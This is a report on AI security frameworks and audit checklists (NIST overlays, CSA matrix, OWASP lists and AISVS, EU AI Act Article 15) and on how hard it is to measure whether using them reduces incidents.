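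NIST hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still offered only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025. NIST plans overlays for five uses, including language-model assistants and single agents, but had no draft of the ones that would suit the refund assistant. The project has a new name because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so older documents use the abbreviation COSAiS.

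In the meantime, a company can use the general catalogue. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches AC-03, NIST's access enforcement control, to three controls in the CSA matrix, including one in the Model Security domain. The shop's record-level access control would fall under AC-03. This crosswalk covers an older version of the matrix with 243 controls, so the team should check the codes against version 1.1.

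### Lists as audit checklists

OWASP's top tens list risks such as "prompt injection", but an auditor needs requirements that a system can pass or fail. OWASP recommends that auditors instead use its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a checklist with three levels of verification for systems that need different amounts of assurance. OWASP has published version 1.0 and locks each version after release. It asks people to include the version number when they cite a requirement, so that readers of an old audit report can still tell which requirement was cited.

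The LLM Top 10 would make a poor checklist for the refund assistant even if every entry were testable. The AI Exchange matches generative AI risks to entries in the 2026 list, but shows no entry for leaks of input data. The shop sends customers' names, addresses and complaints to its supplier with every question, and an auditor who worked through the ten entries might never ask how long the supplier keeps this data.

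A partial copy of a list makes this worse. FINOS, whose readers work in finance, links to only four of the ten entries in OWASP's machine learning list, on a page that describes them as "the ten most critical security risks". The missing entries include model theft, membership inference and input manipulation, which is the main threat to the bank's fraud model. FINOS doesn't present the page as a checklist and does link to the full document, but a hurried auditor could easily mistake the four links for the whole list.

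Longer lists have fewer gaps, but a company can still satisfy them with ineffective controls. The CSA's questionnaire has 320 questions, and a company can submit its own answers to a public registry or pay for an outside audit. A shop could truthfully answer that it limits refunds even if the limit is 5,000 dollars and its most expensive product costs 300, so the limit would never stop a refund. Auditors can catch this by also asking for the control's setting and a test result.

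Huwyler offers his taxonomy as a "definitive" audit checklist. A complete list of threats helps an auditor check whether the company considered each one. The company could answer "not applicable, because we don't train the model" and pass. Information security auditors already work this way under ISO/IEC 27001, which requires companies to justify the controls they leave out. This use of a list fits the AI Exchange procedure well, since it lets a team drop irrelevant threats without hiding the decision.

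### Attack types in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion", confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Most of these terms come from the research tradition that began with the Berkeley group.

The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but it describes evasion as inputs designed to make a model err, which probably covers prompt injection. The article also doesn't rank the attacks or prescribe particular controls. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider still needs an analysis like the one in the AI Exchange.

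Many systems fall outside the article. A model that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk under the Act, but the Act makes an exception for models that detect financial fraud. The lender in the earlier example would therefore have to comply with the article, but the bank's fraud model would not. The shop's refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk either.

The EU postponed the duties in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

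Before then, European standards bodies are supposed to spell out what Article 15 requires in practice. OWASP contributed 70 pages from the AI Exchange to the draft security standard, prEN 18282. If the EU formally adopts the finished standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Volunteers' guidance would then influence what companies have to do, as OWASP's first Top Ten did.

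### Whether using a list reduces incidents

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether companies that use any of these lists, catalogues or scores have fewer security incidents. OWASP, the CSA and NIST describe how to use their documents and who contributed to them, but none offers evidence that using them reduces incidents.

The effect of adopting a list would be hard to measure. Companies that adopt one are probably more careful to begin with, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. They may also monitor their systems better and so record more of the incidents they have.

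An experiment that assigned companies at random would solve the first problem but would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious incident each year and using a list reduces this to 4%. A study with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 6,700 companies in each group. If using the list halved the rate, about 900 in each group would be enough. Insurers might be able to gather data on that many companies from their customers' claims, though without random assignment.

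A smaller experiment could test whether a list helps teams find weaknesses and choose controls. Researchers could give 40 teams the design of the same refund assistant, with a known set of weaknesses, and let half of the teams use a list. They could compare how many weaknesses each group found and which controls it chose for a fixed budget. Shostack suggested a similar test of the Berryville analysis in 2020. The experiment would not show that lists prevent incidents, but if the teams with a list chose no better controls than the others, there would be little reason to expect lists to reduce incidents.
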